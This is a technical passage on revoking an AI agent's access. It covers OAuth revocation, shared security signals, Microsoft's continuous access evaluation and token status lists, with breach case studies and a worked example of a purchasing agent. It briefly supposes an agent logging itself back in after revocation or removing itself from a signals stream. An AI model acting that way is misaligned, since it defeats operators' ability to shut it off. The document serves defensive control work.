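Richer notes that a service can use introspection with structured tokens too, so the mail service could check a self-contained token's signature for routine reading and query the issuer before forwarding or deleting anything. That would keep most of the speed of self-contained tokens while preventing a revoked token from being used for the most damaging actions. The company can arrange this only if it runs the mail service or the provider offers the setting.

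### A draft for revoking everything at once

RFC 7009 requires the caller to supply the token, but an identity team in an emergency more often starts with a name. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes an endpoint for that situation. An outside party, such as a security tool or the company's login provider, sends the authorization server a user's identifier. The server must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but the proposal leaves this optional because it may be impossible for self-contained tokens.

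A successful request returns the code 204, which means only that revocation has begun. Parecki describes an optional notice that the server can send through a separate event system to tell callers when revocation has finished. The caller proves its identity with a signed token, preferably one that lasts five minutes and works only at this endpoint. Parecki also recommends limiting each caller to the users of its own organisation. These precautions matter because anyone who can send such requests can log people out of all their devices.

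The IETF lists Parecki's draft as expired and archived at the end of August, with no version after 06, which is dated 25 February 2026. It was an individual draft, and it does not appear among the working group's documents in IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, a list that runs to June 2026. The group's charter includes new work on authorization for automated agents, so the subject may come back in another form.

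Companies use the mechanism even though no standards group has adopted the specification. Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps* tells administrators to enter an application's logout address under the heading "Global Token Revocation". Parecki works at Okta, which may explain why Okta's product depends on the specification.

An agent fits awkwardly as the subject of such a request, because the draft refers throughout to users. One of its identifier formats is an arbitrary string, so a server that gives agents accounts like those of people could presumably accept an agent's identifier. The weak point is the login after revocation. A person whose account has been stolen has to prove who she is, which the thief can't do. An agent that authenticates with its own key can log in again in a fraction of a second, without anyone's help. The server could comply fully with the draft,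 revoke every token and issue the agent new ones almost immediately. For an agent, revocation has to be combined with a suspension that only a person can lift.

Naming the manager as the subject is no better. It would remove the authority she gave to the purchasing agent, but also log out her phone and disconnect all her other agents. If she then logs in and approves the same agent again out of habit, it regains that authority.

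Global Token Revocation is *frontier* for agents. It is in production for people's accounts, but its specification has expired and has no rule for a subject that can log itself back in.

### Salesloft's Drift, August 2025

The best-documented recent test of mass revocation involved Drift, an application from the sales-software company Salesloft. Customers connected Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for each connection. An intruder stole the tokens and used them to make requests that appeared to come from a trusted integration.

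- **March to June 2025, preparation.** The intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account.
- **Theft, date not given in that account.** The intruder entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took customers' OAuth tokens.
- **8 to 18 August, misuse.** The intruder exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, according to Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from a separate integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
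- **19 August, detection.** Salesloft confirmed the breach on this date, according to Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025).
- **20 August, first revocation.** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also took Drift out of its app store.
- **28 August, second revocation.** Google reported that it had revoked the Drift Email tokens and switched off the connection between Drift and Google Workspace.
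- **7 September, restoration.** Salesforce and Salesloft restored their integration, as SecurityWeek reported. Drift itself had gone offline for a time. Salesloft names it among its services again in a notice about May 2026.

Revocation took about a day once Salesloft had confirmed the breach. By the time it was complete, the intruder had been exporting data for up to twelve days. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make more than 500,000 calls in that time. Faster revocation would have saved at most the last of those days, because most of the delay came before anyone decided to revoke.

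Short-lived access tokens would probably not have helped much. Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the intruder also had refresh tokens. Anyone with a refresh token and any client credentials the server requires can keep getting new access tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce avoided the operator's mistake by revoking both kinds of token.

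However, they revoked tokens at only one issuer. According to the same report, Salesloft said in an early advisory that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. Google had issued the Drift Email tokens, so revoking tokens at Salesforce did not affect them. Google's revocation became public eight days later, and Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. An operator cutting off an agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because each issuer can revoke only its own tokens. Without a list of issuers, the operator will probably start with the one that raised the alarm and find the others later.

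Some customers also invalidated tokens themselves. Workday, a maker of business software, learned of the problem on 23 August, three days after the mass revocation at Salesforce, then disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens. Workday may have been dealing with other connections or taking a precaution.

Revoking the tokens couldn't undo the thefts they had made possible. The intruder searched the exported data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. These credentials still worked after the original tokens were revoked, so Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to search their Salesforce records for such secrets and replace any they found. Similarly, after an agent that could read a mailbox is cut off, somebody has to work out which passwords were in the mailbox.

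### Context.ai and Vercel, spring 2026

A similar theft began in 2026 at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool that connects to its users' accounts. One of those users worked at Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer, but that the intruder appeared to have used a compromised OAuth token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace (The Hacker News, 2026).

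- **February, preparation.** Malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer after the employee downloaded scripts for the game Roblox, according to Securonix (2026).
- **March, theft and partial detection.** Context.ai noticed an intruder in its AWS environment and blocked the access. It did not yet realise that the intruder had taken users' OAuth tokens.
- **March, misuse.** The intruder used a token to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. Trend Micro marks this step as confirmed by both companies. In March and April the intruder moved on to Vercel's internal systems and began reading customers' environment variables, the settings in which applications often keep keys.
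- **10 April, a possible warning.** OpenAI told a Vercel customer that an API key had leaked. This rests on one customer's account.
- **19 April, disclosure.** Vercel published its security bulletin.
- **Revocation and restoration.** The date on which the stolen token stopped working is unclear. On 21 April, Vercel was still investigating with Context.ai, the security firm Mandiant and the police.

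Context.ai appeared to have contained the intrusion in March when it found the intruder and blocked the way in. But the intruder had copies of the tokens, which Google would accept from any machine. Blocking access to the place where tokens are stored doesn't revoke them. After any intrusion into a system that holds an agent's tokens, it is safest to assume that all of them have been copied and to revoke them at every issuer, even without evidence of theft.

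Vercel was badly placed to revoke access early because an employee had connected an outside AI tool to a work account, and the company had no contract with the tool's maker. Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise* reproduces the only technical clue that Vercel released, the OAuth client ID of the Context.ai application. An administrator at another company can search for that ID, see which employees have approved the application and withdraw those grants. The same search works for agents if each has its own client ID.

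In both cases, somebody stole an integration's tokens, and the victims withdrew them or tried to. Neither case involved an agent misbehaving on its own, but withdrawing a misbehaving agent's tokens would work the same way. Detection could differ a good deal, since an agent's operator can watch what it does, while Salesforce's customers saw only queries from an application they had approved.

### When a large provider revokes only the refresh token

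How long access lasts after revocation also depends on how the provider built its services. For example, Okta's Universal Logout function ends a user's sessions in connected applications. But according to Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout*, it revokes only the refresh tokens for a group of Microsoft products that includes Microsoft 365, the Azure Portal, Power BI and Sentinel. The user's sessions in those products continue until the existing access tokens expire or the user signs out, and the time to expiry varies by product.

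In those products, an administrator's logout button therefore only stops token renewal. This may be tolerable for a person, who might sign out or close her laptop, but an agent in the middle of a task will keep using its current token for the minutes left before it expires.

Documentation of this kind explains why there is a delay, but the operator still needs to know how long it lasts in the company's own setup. One way to find out is to revoke a test agent's token, then call each service with it every few seconds until the service refuses. Timing the refusal matters because a system can record a revocation without enforcing it, as Liu, Yu and Zhang found in experiments with agents (*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, 2026).

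### Where the "established" rating stops

Token revocation and introspection are *established*, and agents pose no new problem at this step. The specifications were finished in 2013 and 2015, respectively, and the charter of the IETF's OAuth group lists both as existing functions of the framework. Salesforce and Google have revoked OAuth tokens in practice, though large companies may use their own controls rather than the RFC 7009 endpoint.

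The rating covers the issuer's own records and the services that check them. It doesn't cover services that accept self-contained tokens without checking with the issuer, where revocation only prevents renewal. It also excludes tokens from other issuers and tokens that a sub-agent obtained under its own grant. Many of an agent's calls may fall outside those limits. If the purchasing agent sends 20 of its 30 calls a minute to the mail service, even an established mechanism that works perfectly stops only a third of the agent's traffic at first. The calls to the mail service can continue until 10:40 at the latest.

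### An order of operations

The order matters because an agent can obtain new tokens while the operator is revoking old ones. For the purchasing agent, a workable sequence is this:

1. **Suspend the agent at the issuer.** This stops new tokens and renewals. Deleting the agent's record would also remove the list of what remains to be revoked.
2. **Revoke all its refresh tokens.** If the server can end all of the client's grants in one step, use that.
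3. **Revoke its access tokens.** This takes effect at services that use introspection, once their cached answers run out.
4. **Repeat at every other issuer.** This includes API keys, and credentials that the agent shows to suppliers.
5. **Deal with self-contained tokens.** Ask each service that accepts them to block the agent's client ID, or work out when the last one expires.
6. **Replace the secrets the agent could read.** Start with those that give access to money or to other credentials.
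7. **Watch for refusals.** A 200 from the revocation endpoint is not enough.

Suspending the agent before revoking its refresh tokens can block the revocation, because the revocation endpoint asks for the client's credentials and a server may reject those of a suspended client. An operator that has no administrative control and depends on the endpoint should revoke the refresh tokens first, suspend the agent immediately afterwards, and then check for any token the agent obtained in between. Shutting down the agent's machine too early causes a similar problem if the machine holds the only copy of the tokens, since the endpoint needs their exact text. Keeping the refresh tokens in a separate store, outside the agent's reach, avoids both problems.

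A more drastic option for step 5 is to withdraw the issuer's signing key. Services that fetch the issuer's current keys will then reject the mail token and every other token signed with that key, including those of employees and the payroll script. Any service that has stored the old key will keep accepting these tokens until it refreshes its copy. Withdrawing the key makes sense if someone has stolen it, but it is hard to justify for one purchasing agent with 40 minutes left on its token.

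If the operator finishes the first three steps by 10:02, the accounting system will refuse the agent by 10:03. The mail service will accept the agent for another 37 minutes unless someone notifies it of the revocation, and the supplier has not yet been notified of the problem.

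## Telling other services that access has ended

By 10:02 the company has suspended the purchasing agent and revoked its tokens, but the mail service will accept the agent's self-contained token until 10:40 unless someone notifies it of the revocation.

Services that don't use self-contained tokens can have the same problem. Many web applications check a token once, at login, and then start their own session. If a session lasts eight hours, an agent that logged in at 09:55 can keep working until 17:55, even if the issuer revokes its token in the meantime. The issuer can't end that session and may have no record of it. Services also store copies of permissions and group memberships to avoid repeated lookups, and these copies go out of date in the same way.

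### Setting up a stream

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework (SSF) gives companies a standard way to send each other security notices. Two companion specifications define the notices. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) mostly covers changes to sessions and credentials, and Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts.

Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, call the sender a *transmitter* and the recipient a *receiver*. In the running example, these are the company's authorization server and the mail service. The receiver sets up the connection, called a *stream*:

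1. The mail service reads the transmitter's configuration from a standard address, including where to find the keys for checking signatures.
2. It requests a stream, listing the event types it wants and how it wants to receive them. The transmitter replies with the types it will actually send, which may be fewer.
3. The two sides settle which subjects (people, devices or programs) the stream covers. Some transmitters include every appropriate subject by default, while others include none until the receiver adds them.
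4. The mail service asks for a *verification event*, a test message that shows whether the stream works.

An agent can easily be overlooked at step 3. If the mail service adds each new employee to the stream but not agents, the transmitter won't send the event about the purchasing agent. A successful reply to an "add" request doesn't guarantee that the agent was added, because transmitters may silently ignore such requests to avoid revealing who has an account.

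A stream can also stop working later. A transmitter that pauses a stream should hold events for later delivery, though it may drop some. If it disables the stream, it holds no events. Transmitters can also close streams for inactivity. With push delivery, only the receiver's calls to the management interface count as activity, so a mail service that only receives events could lose its stream. Tulshibagwale and colleagues require a notice when the transmitter pauses or disables a stream, but they don't mention one for deletion.

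### One event for the purchasing agent

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight event types. The one the company needs is "session revoked". Written out in words, the event for the purchasing agent could look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The company's authorization server | Names the issuer of the event |
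| aud | The mail service | Names the intended receiver |
| jti | A unique identifier | Lets the receiver acknowledge this event |
| iat | 10:02:01 | Gives the time the event was issued |
| sub_id | Application: purchasing agent; tenant: the company | Identifies whose access has ended |
| events | Session revoked at 10:02:00; reason: agent suspended | Describes what happened |

The "sub_id" field identifies the agent. For an employee, it would usually contain a "user" entry, such as her email address. The specification allows for "robotic" subjects but has no "agent" entry, so the closest fit is "application". An event that names the application without a user covers all the agent's sessions at the mail service. If it also named the manager, it would cover only the sessions in which the agent acts for her.

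Companies may add their own entries, so two of them could agree on one called "agent". If an event then names the manager as "user" and the purchasing agent as "agent", a receiver that doesn't know the new entry and skips it will log the manager out of everything. The transmitter can prevent this by marking the entry as critical, but then a receiver that can't process it has to discard the whole event, and the agent keeps its access. Using "application" avoids both problems, provided that each agent has its own registration.

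Some of the other event types are useful for agents too. A "credential change" event can report that a certificate has been revoked, identified by its serial number. A "risk level change" event could prompt a service to restrict the agent while the operator investigates. Services can also send "session established" events to the company, which would give it a current list of where the agent is logged in.

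### Delivery, acknowledgement and action

With push delivery, the transmitter sends each event to the receiver as soon as it can. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues, RFC 8935) requires the receiver to check that the event is authentic, that it is the intended recipient, and that it accepts events from this issuer and this transmitter. The receiver then stores the event and replies with the code 202, which it should do before anything else. A 202 therefore confirms that the event was stored, but not that the agent has lost access. After that reply, the receiver can't count on getting the event again.

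With polling, the receiver asks the transmitter for events. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (RFC 8936; Backman, 2020) describes two ways to do this. In short polling, the transmitter answers at once, even if there are no events. In long polling, the default, it keeps the request open until an event occurs or a time limit passes. The receiver acknowledges events by listing their identifiers, usually in its next request. The transmitter may discard events that go uncollected for too long.

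The mail service then has to act on the event. It could store a rule to refuse any token issued to the purchasing agent before 10:02, and check each incoming token against it. It would have to keep the rule until 10:40, when the agent's last token expires.

But neither delivery standard requires it to do so. Backman and colleagues write that these events "are not commands", and under SSF each deployment determines whether an event is only informational or must be enforced. The company therefore needs a separate agreement with its mail provider about what happens after a "session revoked" event. Liu and colleagues found that even a receiver that intends to comply may store an event and never enforce it.

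### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

The largest deployment described here is Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE), which links its identity service, Entra ID, to its own applications. Microsoft previewed CAE in October 2020 and made it generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams as the first services covered. Wong (2025), a Microsoft product manager, announced support for continuous access evaluation in Azure DevOps, the company's software-development service, which was planned to reach all customers by mid-December 2025. Several Dynamics 365 business applications also support it, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Power Platform.

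Entra ID informs these services of five kinds of event:

- An administrator deletes or disables a user's account.
- Somebody changes or resets the user's password.
- The user gets multifactor authentication.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Entra ID detects a high risk for the user (SharePoint doesn't support this one).

When a client next presents its token, the service checks for such events and can refuse the token even if it hasn't expired. The service also sends a *claim challenge*, an instruction to stop using the stored token and return to Entra ID, where the client must satisfy the current rules to get a new one.

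Microsoft aims for near-instant enforcement of these events but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. In that time the purchasing agent could make 450 calls, as many as with a 15-minute token and no events. Typical delays may be much shorter, but an operator who has to plan for the worst case can't count on ending access any faster than with 15-minute tokens.

CAE improves reliability. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk. With CAE, it lengthened them, first to 24 hours and now to as much as 28. A client with a 28-hour token can keep working through a long outage at the issuer, and Microsoft argues that security doesn't suffer because access ends in response to events rather than when the token expires.

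This argument depends on the events arriving. If one is lost, an agent with a fresh 28-hour token could make 50,400 calls, compared with 1,800 on a one-hour token. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also warns that longer lifetimes "Aren't Necessarily Good". Clients that don't support claim challenges keep the usual one-hour tokens, so the software library used to build an agent may determine how long its tokens last.

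CAE is slower for new access policies and group memberships, which can take up to a day to reach the services, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. Removing an agent's account from a group is therefore a poor way to cut it off in an emergency. If an administrator disables an account because of a false alarm and then enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise it, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. CAE doesn't cover guest accounts, which companies often give to outside partners.

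### Which agents it covers

Those five events all concern users. If the purchasing agent reads mail with authority delegated by the manager, an event affecting her account, such as a password reset, will end the agent's access. The company would have to disrupt her work to stop the agent this way.

Microsoft has a separate version of continuous access evaluation for software that acts under its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's cloud data. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes a *service principal*, an application's identity in a company's directory, or when Entra ID rates that identity as high-risk.

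Coverage depends on how the company has set up its agent. An agent that the company built itself and registered as a service principal can be covered, but one that uses a managed identity can't. That is unfortunate, because managed identities spare developers from storing secrets by having Microsoft handle the credentials. According to Microsoft's *Workload identity*, its access policies for workloads also don't cover third-party or multi-tenant applications, which will include many agents that companies buy from vendors. The newer identities in Entra Agent ID may not be covered even though service principals are, so a company using them should test whether they are.

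Where the workload version applies, it can interrupt a running job. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes a connector that reads account data from Entra ID. With CAE switched on, a long import fails if an administrator disables the connector's service principal partway through. An export that the purchasing agent started just before 10:00 could fail in the same way.

Microsoft is still promoting this use. *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reported that Microsoft published a post on 26 August 2026 about instantly revoking service principals' tokens.

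### Push, polling and introspection compared

A service can also learn of a revocation by asking the issuer about each token, which is called introspection. The table compares the three methods for a service that 1,000 agents each call 30 times a minute.

| | Push | Short polling every 10 seconds | Introspection, answers kept for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in normal operation | Delivery and processing time | Up to 10 seconds, plus processing | Up to 10 seconds |
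| Late calls per agent | Few, if processing is quick | About 5 | About 5 |
| Load on the issuer | One message per event | 6 requests a minute | 6,000 requests a minute |
| The issuer goes down | The service notices nothing | The next poll fails | The next query fails |
| The service goes down | The issuer may try again later | Events wait, unless the issuer discards them | The next query returns the current status |

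Polling creates a thousandth of the load of introspection here because one request covers all the agents. Long polling removes most of the remaining delay, but each receiver has to keep a connection open. Introspection creates the most load, but it is the only one of the three that can't miss an event, because the service checks the current state every time.

Liu and colleagues tried both delivery methods with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. In one test, one receiver used push and the other used polling. Until the second receiver polled, its gateway kept allowing calls that the first receiver's gateway refused. After the poll, both gateways refused all 225 test calls. They also point out that polling can't recover a pushed event that the receiver has already acknowledged, because the transmitter no longer lists it as pending. Adding polling as a backup therefore doesn't help a receiver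 that stored an event but failed to act on it.

Services can combine the methods. For example, the mail service can receive pushed events and also query the issuer before risky actions. If an event revoking an agent's access is lost, the agent can then still do ordinary reading, but the query blocks anything risky.

### Refusing or accepting when no news arrives

With push delivery, a receiver can't easily tell a broken stream from a quiet one, because revocations are rare and a stream may carry nothing for weeks. The verification event helps. If the mail service requests one every minute and three in a row don't arrive, it can conclude that its information may be out of date. The transmitter can limit how often receivers ask, so the two sides have to agree on the interval.

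The service must then either *fail closed*, refusing all calls until the stream recovers, or *fail open*, continuing to accept the last known permissions. SSF doesn't specify which, and Liu and colleagues also leave the choice to each application.

Suppose the stream breaks for ten minutes once a month. Failing closed stops all 1,000 agents during the outage, losing about 167 hours of agent work in total. Failing open does harm only if the company needs to cut off an agent during the outage. If outages and emergencies were unrelated, a given emergency would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of starting during an outage, and failing open would seem clearly better.

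But outages and emergencies are often related. An intruder who can interrupt the stream will do so when it matters, and an attack on the identity system may cause both the outage and the need for revocation. An agent with administrative rights at the receiving service might be able to remove itself from the stream. Tulshibagwale and colleagues foresee such malicious removals and allow transmitters to keep sending events about a removed subject for a while, but they don't require it.

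For most companies, a time limit that varies by action is probably better than a single rule. The mail service might let agents read mail for 15 minutes after the last successful verification but send it for only three. An ordering system could refuse new orders as soon as it misses a verification. Short token lifetimes are a backstop, because even a service that fails open will refuse an expired token. A 28-hour token provides little of that protection.

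### Specifications, products and maturity

The OpenID Foundation approved SSF, CAEP and RISC as Final Specifications in September 2025. That status means the text can no longer be revised and adds intellectual-property protections, as Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real-time digital identity security signals* explains. The work took more than six years and involved tens of companies, according to *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications* (Tulshibagwale, 2025). Both delivery methods are IETF standards-track specifications.

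The OpenID Foundation has since worked on making products compatible. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (February 2026) sets out the minimum features that transmitters and receivers need, with use cases for "session revoked" and "credential change". A product can comply without supporting every use case, so a buyer should check that both the transmitter and the receiver handle "session revoked".

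Microsoft's deployment is weaker evidence for the standard than its size suggests, because CAE became generally available more than three years before CAEP was final, and Microsoft runs both the issuer and the services. The deployment shows that event-driven revocation can work at scale within one company's products, but not that two companies' products will work together.

SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes an identity platform that monitors changes in a person's status and sends session-revocation events to outside receivers. Keycloak can also send events, but the feature was still labelled experimental in the version Liu and colleagues tested.

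Interoperability Profiling for Secure Identity in the Enterprise (IPSIE), an OpenID Foundation working group, develops profiles that select options from existing standards so that products from different vendors behave alike. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper prepared for the Foundation, recommends that agents follow strict profiles of existing identity standards and points to IPSIE for guidance. A profile could help cut off an agent's access if it specified which events services should accept and what they should do with them. The recommendation isn't evidence that products for agents already conform, so it doesn't raise the maturity rating.

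Shared signals are *emerging* for human sessions. The specifications are finished and Microsoft has years of production experience, but companies have only a short record of exchanging signals with each other. Shared signals are still *frontier* for agents because Microsoft supports workloads only in limited cases, the specifications have no standard entry for an agent, and the evidence from agents comes from experiments.

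The two companies also have to set up a stream in advance. The mail provider may well agree to that for a large customer. The supplier in the running example has no stream with the company. If it serves 500 customers with separate issuers, it would need 500 streams to hear about all their agents.

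## Publishing credential status in a list

The supplier in the running example receives no events from the company and has no account at its authorization server. It sees only the credential that the purchasing agent presents with its orders. If the company issued that credential for 30 days and the supplier can't check its status, the agent could keep ordering for weeks after 10:00.

Introspection would solve this, but the supplier would need an account with each of its 500 customers' issuers. Each time the supplier sent a query, the issuer would also learn which agent was dealing with the supplier, and when. A status list avoids both problems because the supplier downloads the status of many credentials at once.

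*Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) illustrates the privacy problem with a driver's licence used to prove someone's age at a bar. If the bar asks the licensing authority to check the licence, the authority learns where the holder drinks. A company that issues its own agent's credential would learn little from the supplier's queries, because it probably logs the agent's calls already. Privacy matters more if the agent's vendor issues the credential, because the vendor would then learn which suppliers its customers use.

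*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines the IETF's version of a status list, which works for JWTs and several other kinds of signed credential. It gives OAuth access tokens as an example, so the mail service could use a status list too.

### Building the list

The issuer's part runs as follows:

1. When the company issues the credential, it assigns the credential an *index*, a position on a list. It writes the index and the list's web address into the credential.
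2. It creates an array with one, two, four or eight bits for each credential. The bits normally start at zero, which means valid.
3. To revoke the credential, it changes the value at that index. The credential itself doesn't change, and the agent still has it.
4. It compresses the array.
5. It puts the compressed array into a signed token together with the list's address and the time of issue. It should also include an expiry time and a caching time.
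6. It publishes the token at the address.

The list is signed, so another company can host it but can't alter it unnoticed. The credential's issuer can also authorize someone else to sign the list. For agents bought from a vendor, this could let the vendor issue the credentials while the customer controls their status.

### Reading the list

When the purchasing agent presents its credential, the supplier takes these steps:

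1. It checks the credential's signature and expiry time. If either check fails, it rejects the credential and normally doesn't download the list.
2. It reads the index and the address, and downloads the list unless it has a recent copy.
3. It verifies the list's signature, checks that the list hasn't expired, and confirms that the address in the list matches the one in the credential. The last check prevents someone from substituting another list by the same issuer.
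4. It decompresses the array and reads the value at the index.
5. It accepts or refuses the credential according to that value.

IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) requires the supplier to reject a credential whose index lies beyond the end of the list. Earlier versions only recommended this. According to the document history, the rule became mandatory after the reviewer Orie Steele, who also co-wrote the W3C specification, asked what it would mean to accept a token whose status nobody could determine.

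For other failures, such as a list that the supplier can't download, rejecting the credential is still only a recommendation. A supplier that accepts the credential anyway may therefore conform, so an operator should ask in advance how the supplier handles these failures.

### Decoding a small list by hand

Looker and colleagues give an example with 16 credentials and one bit for each. The decompressed array is two bytes, B9 and A3 in hexadecimal.

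| | First byte | Second byte |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | B9 | A3 |
| Bits | 1011 1001 | 1010 0011 |
| Index, left to right | 7 to 0 | 15 to 8 |

The bytes run from left to right, but the bits within each byte run from right to left, starting with the least significant. Both counts start at zero. Suppose the purchasing agent has index 9. Dividing 9 by 8 gives 1 with a remainder of 1, so the agent's bit is in byte 1 at position 1, which is the second bit from the right in the second byte. That bit is 1, so the credential is revoked.

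Code that counts from the left would find a 0 there and accept the agent. If 1% of the credentials on a large list are revoked at random, this mistake will make a service accept about 99% of the revoked ones but refuse only about 1% of the valid ones, so ordinary testing might not expose it. The draft includes test data for checking the decoding.

A list with *b* bits per credential stores the value for index *i* starting at bit *i* × *b*. Dividing this number by 8 gives the byte, and the remainder gives the position within it. The draft's second example has two bits per credential and the bytes C9, 44 and F9. The value for index 9 starts at bit 9 × 2 = 18, which is two whole bytes and a remainder of 2. The third byte, F9, is 1111 1001 in binary. Counting from 0 at the right, the two bits starting at position 2 are 10, or 2 in decimal, which means suspended.

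The list includes the number of bits it uses for each credential. Software that instead assumes one bit would look for index 9 in the byte 44, find a 0 and treat the suspended credential as valid.

### Valid, invalid and suspended

The IETF draft defines three general values:

| Value | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | VALID | The credential is valid |
| 1 | INVALID | The issuer has revoked or cancelled it |
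| 2 | SUSPENDED | It is temporarily invalid |

Applications can use value 3 and values 12 to 15 for their own purposes. A status of VALID doesn't override any other failed check, so an expired credential stays expired even if the list marks it VALID.

A status list can also communicate a suspension to the supplier. At 10:02 the operator could set the purchasing agent's value to 2 and start investigating. If the suspicion proves wrong, the operator sets the value back to 0 and the agent continues with the same credential. If it proves correct, the operator changes the value to 1.

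The supplier could also hold the agent's open orders during a suspension and cancel them after a revocation. The draft doesn't require either, so the company and the supplier would have to agree on this arrangement.

Suspension needs at least two bits per credential, which doubles the array's uncompressed size. The supplier may also never see a short suspension. If the company publishes lists at 10:00 and 10:15, suspends the agent at 10:02 and reinstates it at 10:12, neither list will show the suspension. If a list does show the suspension, the supplier may keep refusing the agent after the investigation ends, until the supplier downloads a newer list.

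Anyone who has seen the credential, including suppliers the agent no longer uses, knows its index and can keep checking its status. A suspension would suggest to them that something was wrong. Looker and colleagues therefore advise issuers to consider revoking the credential and issuing a new one instead. This is easier for an agent than for a person with a plastic card, because the agent can receive a new credential in seconds. Suspension is more useful if the supplier has to approve each new credential by hand.

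### The size of a list

Looker and colleagues compare a status list with a compressed list of the revoked credentials' identifiers, which is roughly how traditional certificate revocation lists work. These are their figures for one million credentials, without signatures or other metadata:

| Share revoked | Status list | List of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 442 bytes | 1.6 KB |
| 0.1% | 2.2 KB | 16.4 KB |
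| 1% | 13.7 KB | 157.7 KB |
| 10% | 67.6 KB | 1.5 MB |
| 50% | 122.1 KB | 7.6 MB |

The identifiers in this comparison are random 128-bit numbers, which hardly compress, so the 10,000 needed at 1% revoked take about 16 bytes each. A status list doesn't need to store identifiers, because a credential's position in the list already identifies it. When few credentials are revoked, the list also has long runs of zeros, which compress well. With half the entries revoked at random, the list has no pattern to compress and takes up its full million bits. Shorter identifiers would narrow the difference in size.

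The supplier can download such lists often. If each of its 500 customers published a 13.7 KB list and the supplier fetched all of them every 15 minutes, it would make 2,000 downloads an hour, totalling about 27 MB. Most companies would have far fewer than a million credentials. The number of downloads doesn't depend on how many calls the agents make.

Agents can use up positions in a status list quickly because each reissued credential needs a new one. A company with 1,000 agents, each holding three one-hour tokens, would use 72,000 positions a day, or 864,000 with five-minute tokens. The issuer can stop publishing a list once every credential on it has expired, but by then it will have started several others.

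The agent loses access when its token expires or when the service receives notice of the revocation, whichever comes first. A status list that the company publishes every 15 minutes therefore adds little for the five-minute tokens, because most of them will expire before the next list appears. Status lists are most useful for credentials that last hours or days, like the one the agent shows to the supplier.

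### How long a revocation can go unseen

The issuer can control the delay with two fields in the list. The "ttl" ("time to live") field indicates how long a service may keep its copy before it should look for a new one. The "exp" field gives the expiry time, after which a service must not rely on the list.

Suppose the company publishes a new list every 15 minutes and sets the caching time to 15 minutes as well. Events could then run like this:

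- **10:00.** The company publishes a list in which the agent's credential is valid.
- **10:02.** The operator revokes the credential.
- **10:14.** The supplier downloads the list from 10:00, which is still the latest.
- **10:15.** The company publishes a new list that shows the revocation.
- **10:29.** The supplier's copy is now 15 minutes old. The supplier downloads the new list and refuses the agent.

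The revocation went unseen for 27 minutes. In the worst case, the operator revokes the credential just after one list appears, and the supplier downloads that list just before the next one appears. The delay is then about 30 minutes. If the agent sends all of its 30 calls a minute to services that use the list, it can make 900 calls in that time.

Services can also count the 15 minutes from the time the company issued the list. The supplier would then replace the 10:00 list at 10:15, however recently the supplier had downloaded it. This cuts the longest delay to about 15 minutes, or 450 calls, plus a little time for signing and distribution.

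| New list every | Longest delay, counting from download | Longest delay, counting from issue |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes (900 calls) | 15 minutes (450 calls) |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes (300 calls) | 5 minutes (150 calls) |
| 1 minute | 2 minutes (60 calls) | 1 minute (30 calls) |

The table's figures apply when the caching time equals the publication interval. If revocations and downloads happen at random times, the average delay is half the maximum.

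Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download because it spreads the load on the host. If 9,000 services each refresh a list every 15 minutes, this produces about ten downloads a second, whereas counting from the time of issue makes all 9,000 requests arrive at once. For critical uses, they suggest counting from the time of issue because it is faster. A company whose agents deal with a few dozen suppliers needn't worry about the load, but each supplier chooses which method to use.

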